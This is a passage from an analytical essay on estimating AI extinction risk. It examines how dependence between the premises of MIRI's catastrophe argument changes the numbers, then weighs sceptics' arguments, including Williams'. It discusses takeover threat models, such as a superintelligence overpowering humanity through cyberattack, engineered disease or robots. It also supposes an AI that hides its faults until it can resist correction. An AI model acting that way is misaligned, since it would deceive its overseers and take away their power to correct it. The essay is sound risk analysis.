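Multiplying probabilities can support either side. If catastrophe requires five premises to be true, at 0.9 each, its chance is 59 per cent, but survival gets that same chance if it requires five safeguards to hold, also at 0.9 each. Dividing the story into more steps also gives a smaller product, unless the chance of each step rises to match. Ten steps at 0.9 each give only 0.35.

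The five premises of the catastrophe argument are almost certainly not independent. Very fast progress would make it more likely both that a superintelligence could overpower everyone and that developers would miss its wrong goals. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance of fast progress, in which case each premise independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and that all five are false if progress is slow. Each premise then has an overall probability of 0.6, as in the second row. But the chance that all five are true is ⅔ × 0.9⁵, or 0.39, about five times the 0.08 given by multiplying the five overall probabilities together.

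Dependence between the premises can also lower the probability of catastrophe. If models show unmistakable signs of wrong goals, governments become more likely to stop developers from building a superintelligence, so evidence for one premise counts against another. The correct method is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiply the estimates. People find this hard, and often give a later premise a low probability because they still doubt the earlier ones.

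Routes to disaster also overlap. A cyberattack, an engineered disease and a robot army might all require the same hostile superintelligence. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such an AI exists, and that if it does, each of five routes has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Each route then has an overall probability of 0.1, but the chance of disaster is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 0.19, compared with 0.41 if the five routes were fully independent. The attempts could also interfere with one another, since discovery of one would put people on guard against the rest.

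Some routes to catastrophe share fewer of MIRI's premises. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would bring, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, and that people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk. A perfectly obedient AI could help someone build a weapon. So catastrophe could still happen even if one of MIRI's five premises is false, and the probability that all five are true is only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

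MIRI's estimate of a risk above 90 per cent, which assumes that governments don't intervene, requires high confidence in all five premises. If the premises were independent and were the only way to reach extinction, each would need a probability of about 98 per cent. Even with the strongest possible positive dependence between them, none could fall below 90 per cent. That is a great deal of confidence to place in claims about how goals form in machines that nobody has built. A total risk of 10 or 20 per cent would require far less confidence and would still be alarming.

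### From constraints to safety

Sceptics sometimes present a forecast as a deduction too. They argue that no AI will overpower everyone, because every agent has to wait for results, obey physics and face opponents. That conclusion doesn't follow. Cortés had to wait for ships, obey physics and face far more opponents than he had soldiers, and he still conquered the Aztec Empire. The argument is valid only if sceptics add that the constraints are tight enough to stop any superintelligence that developers might build. That is an empirical claim, and it is almost exactly the negation of MIRI's last premise.

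Sceptics have no better measurements to support their premise than MIRI has for its own. Fukuyama's statement that a superintelligent machine would have no way of overcoming local politics is a prediction, though it sounds like a consequence of what politics is. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes this distinction when it disputes the claim that there are strict "speed limits" to AI progress. Nearly everyone agrees that some limits exist, so the dispute is over how strict they are.

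Someone who says that extinction is nearly certain has to defend every step of the argument, so a sceptic can reject that certainty by casting reasonable doubt on one step. But a sceptic who concludes that people can safely carry on has to show that the remaining risk is very small, and pointing out a weak premise doesn't do that.

Williams is a sceptic who accepts this. He divides the advocates' view into three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He first argues that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a claim about the fastest change in history needs extraordinary evidence. But he thinks that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the best of them dispute only the speed and scale of these changes, not their direction.

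He also notes that presuming against surprises has led to poor forecasts about AI. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. By contrast, a scenario of AI development up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 has held up well. These two examples are a small sample, and both concern what AI can do, not whether it will turn against people.

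Williams infers that societies should take the advocates' view seriously when they make decisions, even if it is probably wrong. That follows, since a modest chance of losing everything is worth a lot of effort to avoid. But his distinction between direction and speed can understate the sceptics' achievement. If superintelligence took thirty years to arrive instead of three, regulators could write rules, rival AIs would have time to catch up, and engineers could correct many generations of weaker systems. This would make several premises of the catastrophe argument less likely, especially that governments will fail to intervene and that one AI could overpower everyone. The extra years would help much less with an AI whose faults stay hidden until it is strong enough to resist correction.
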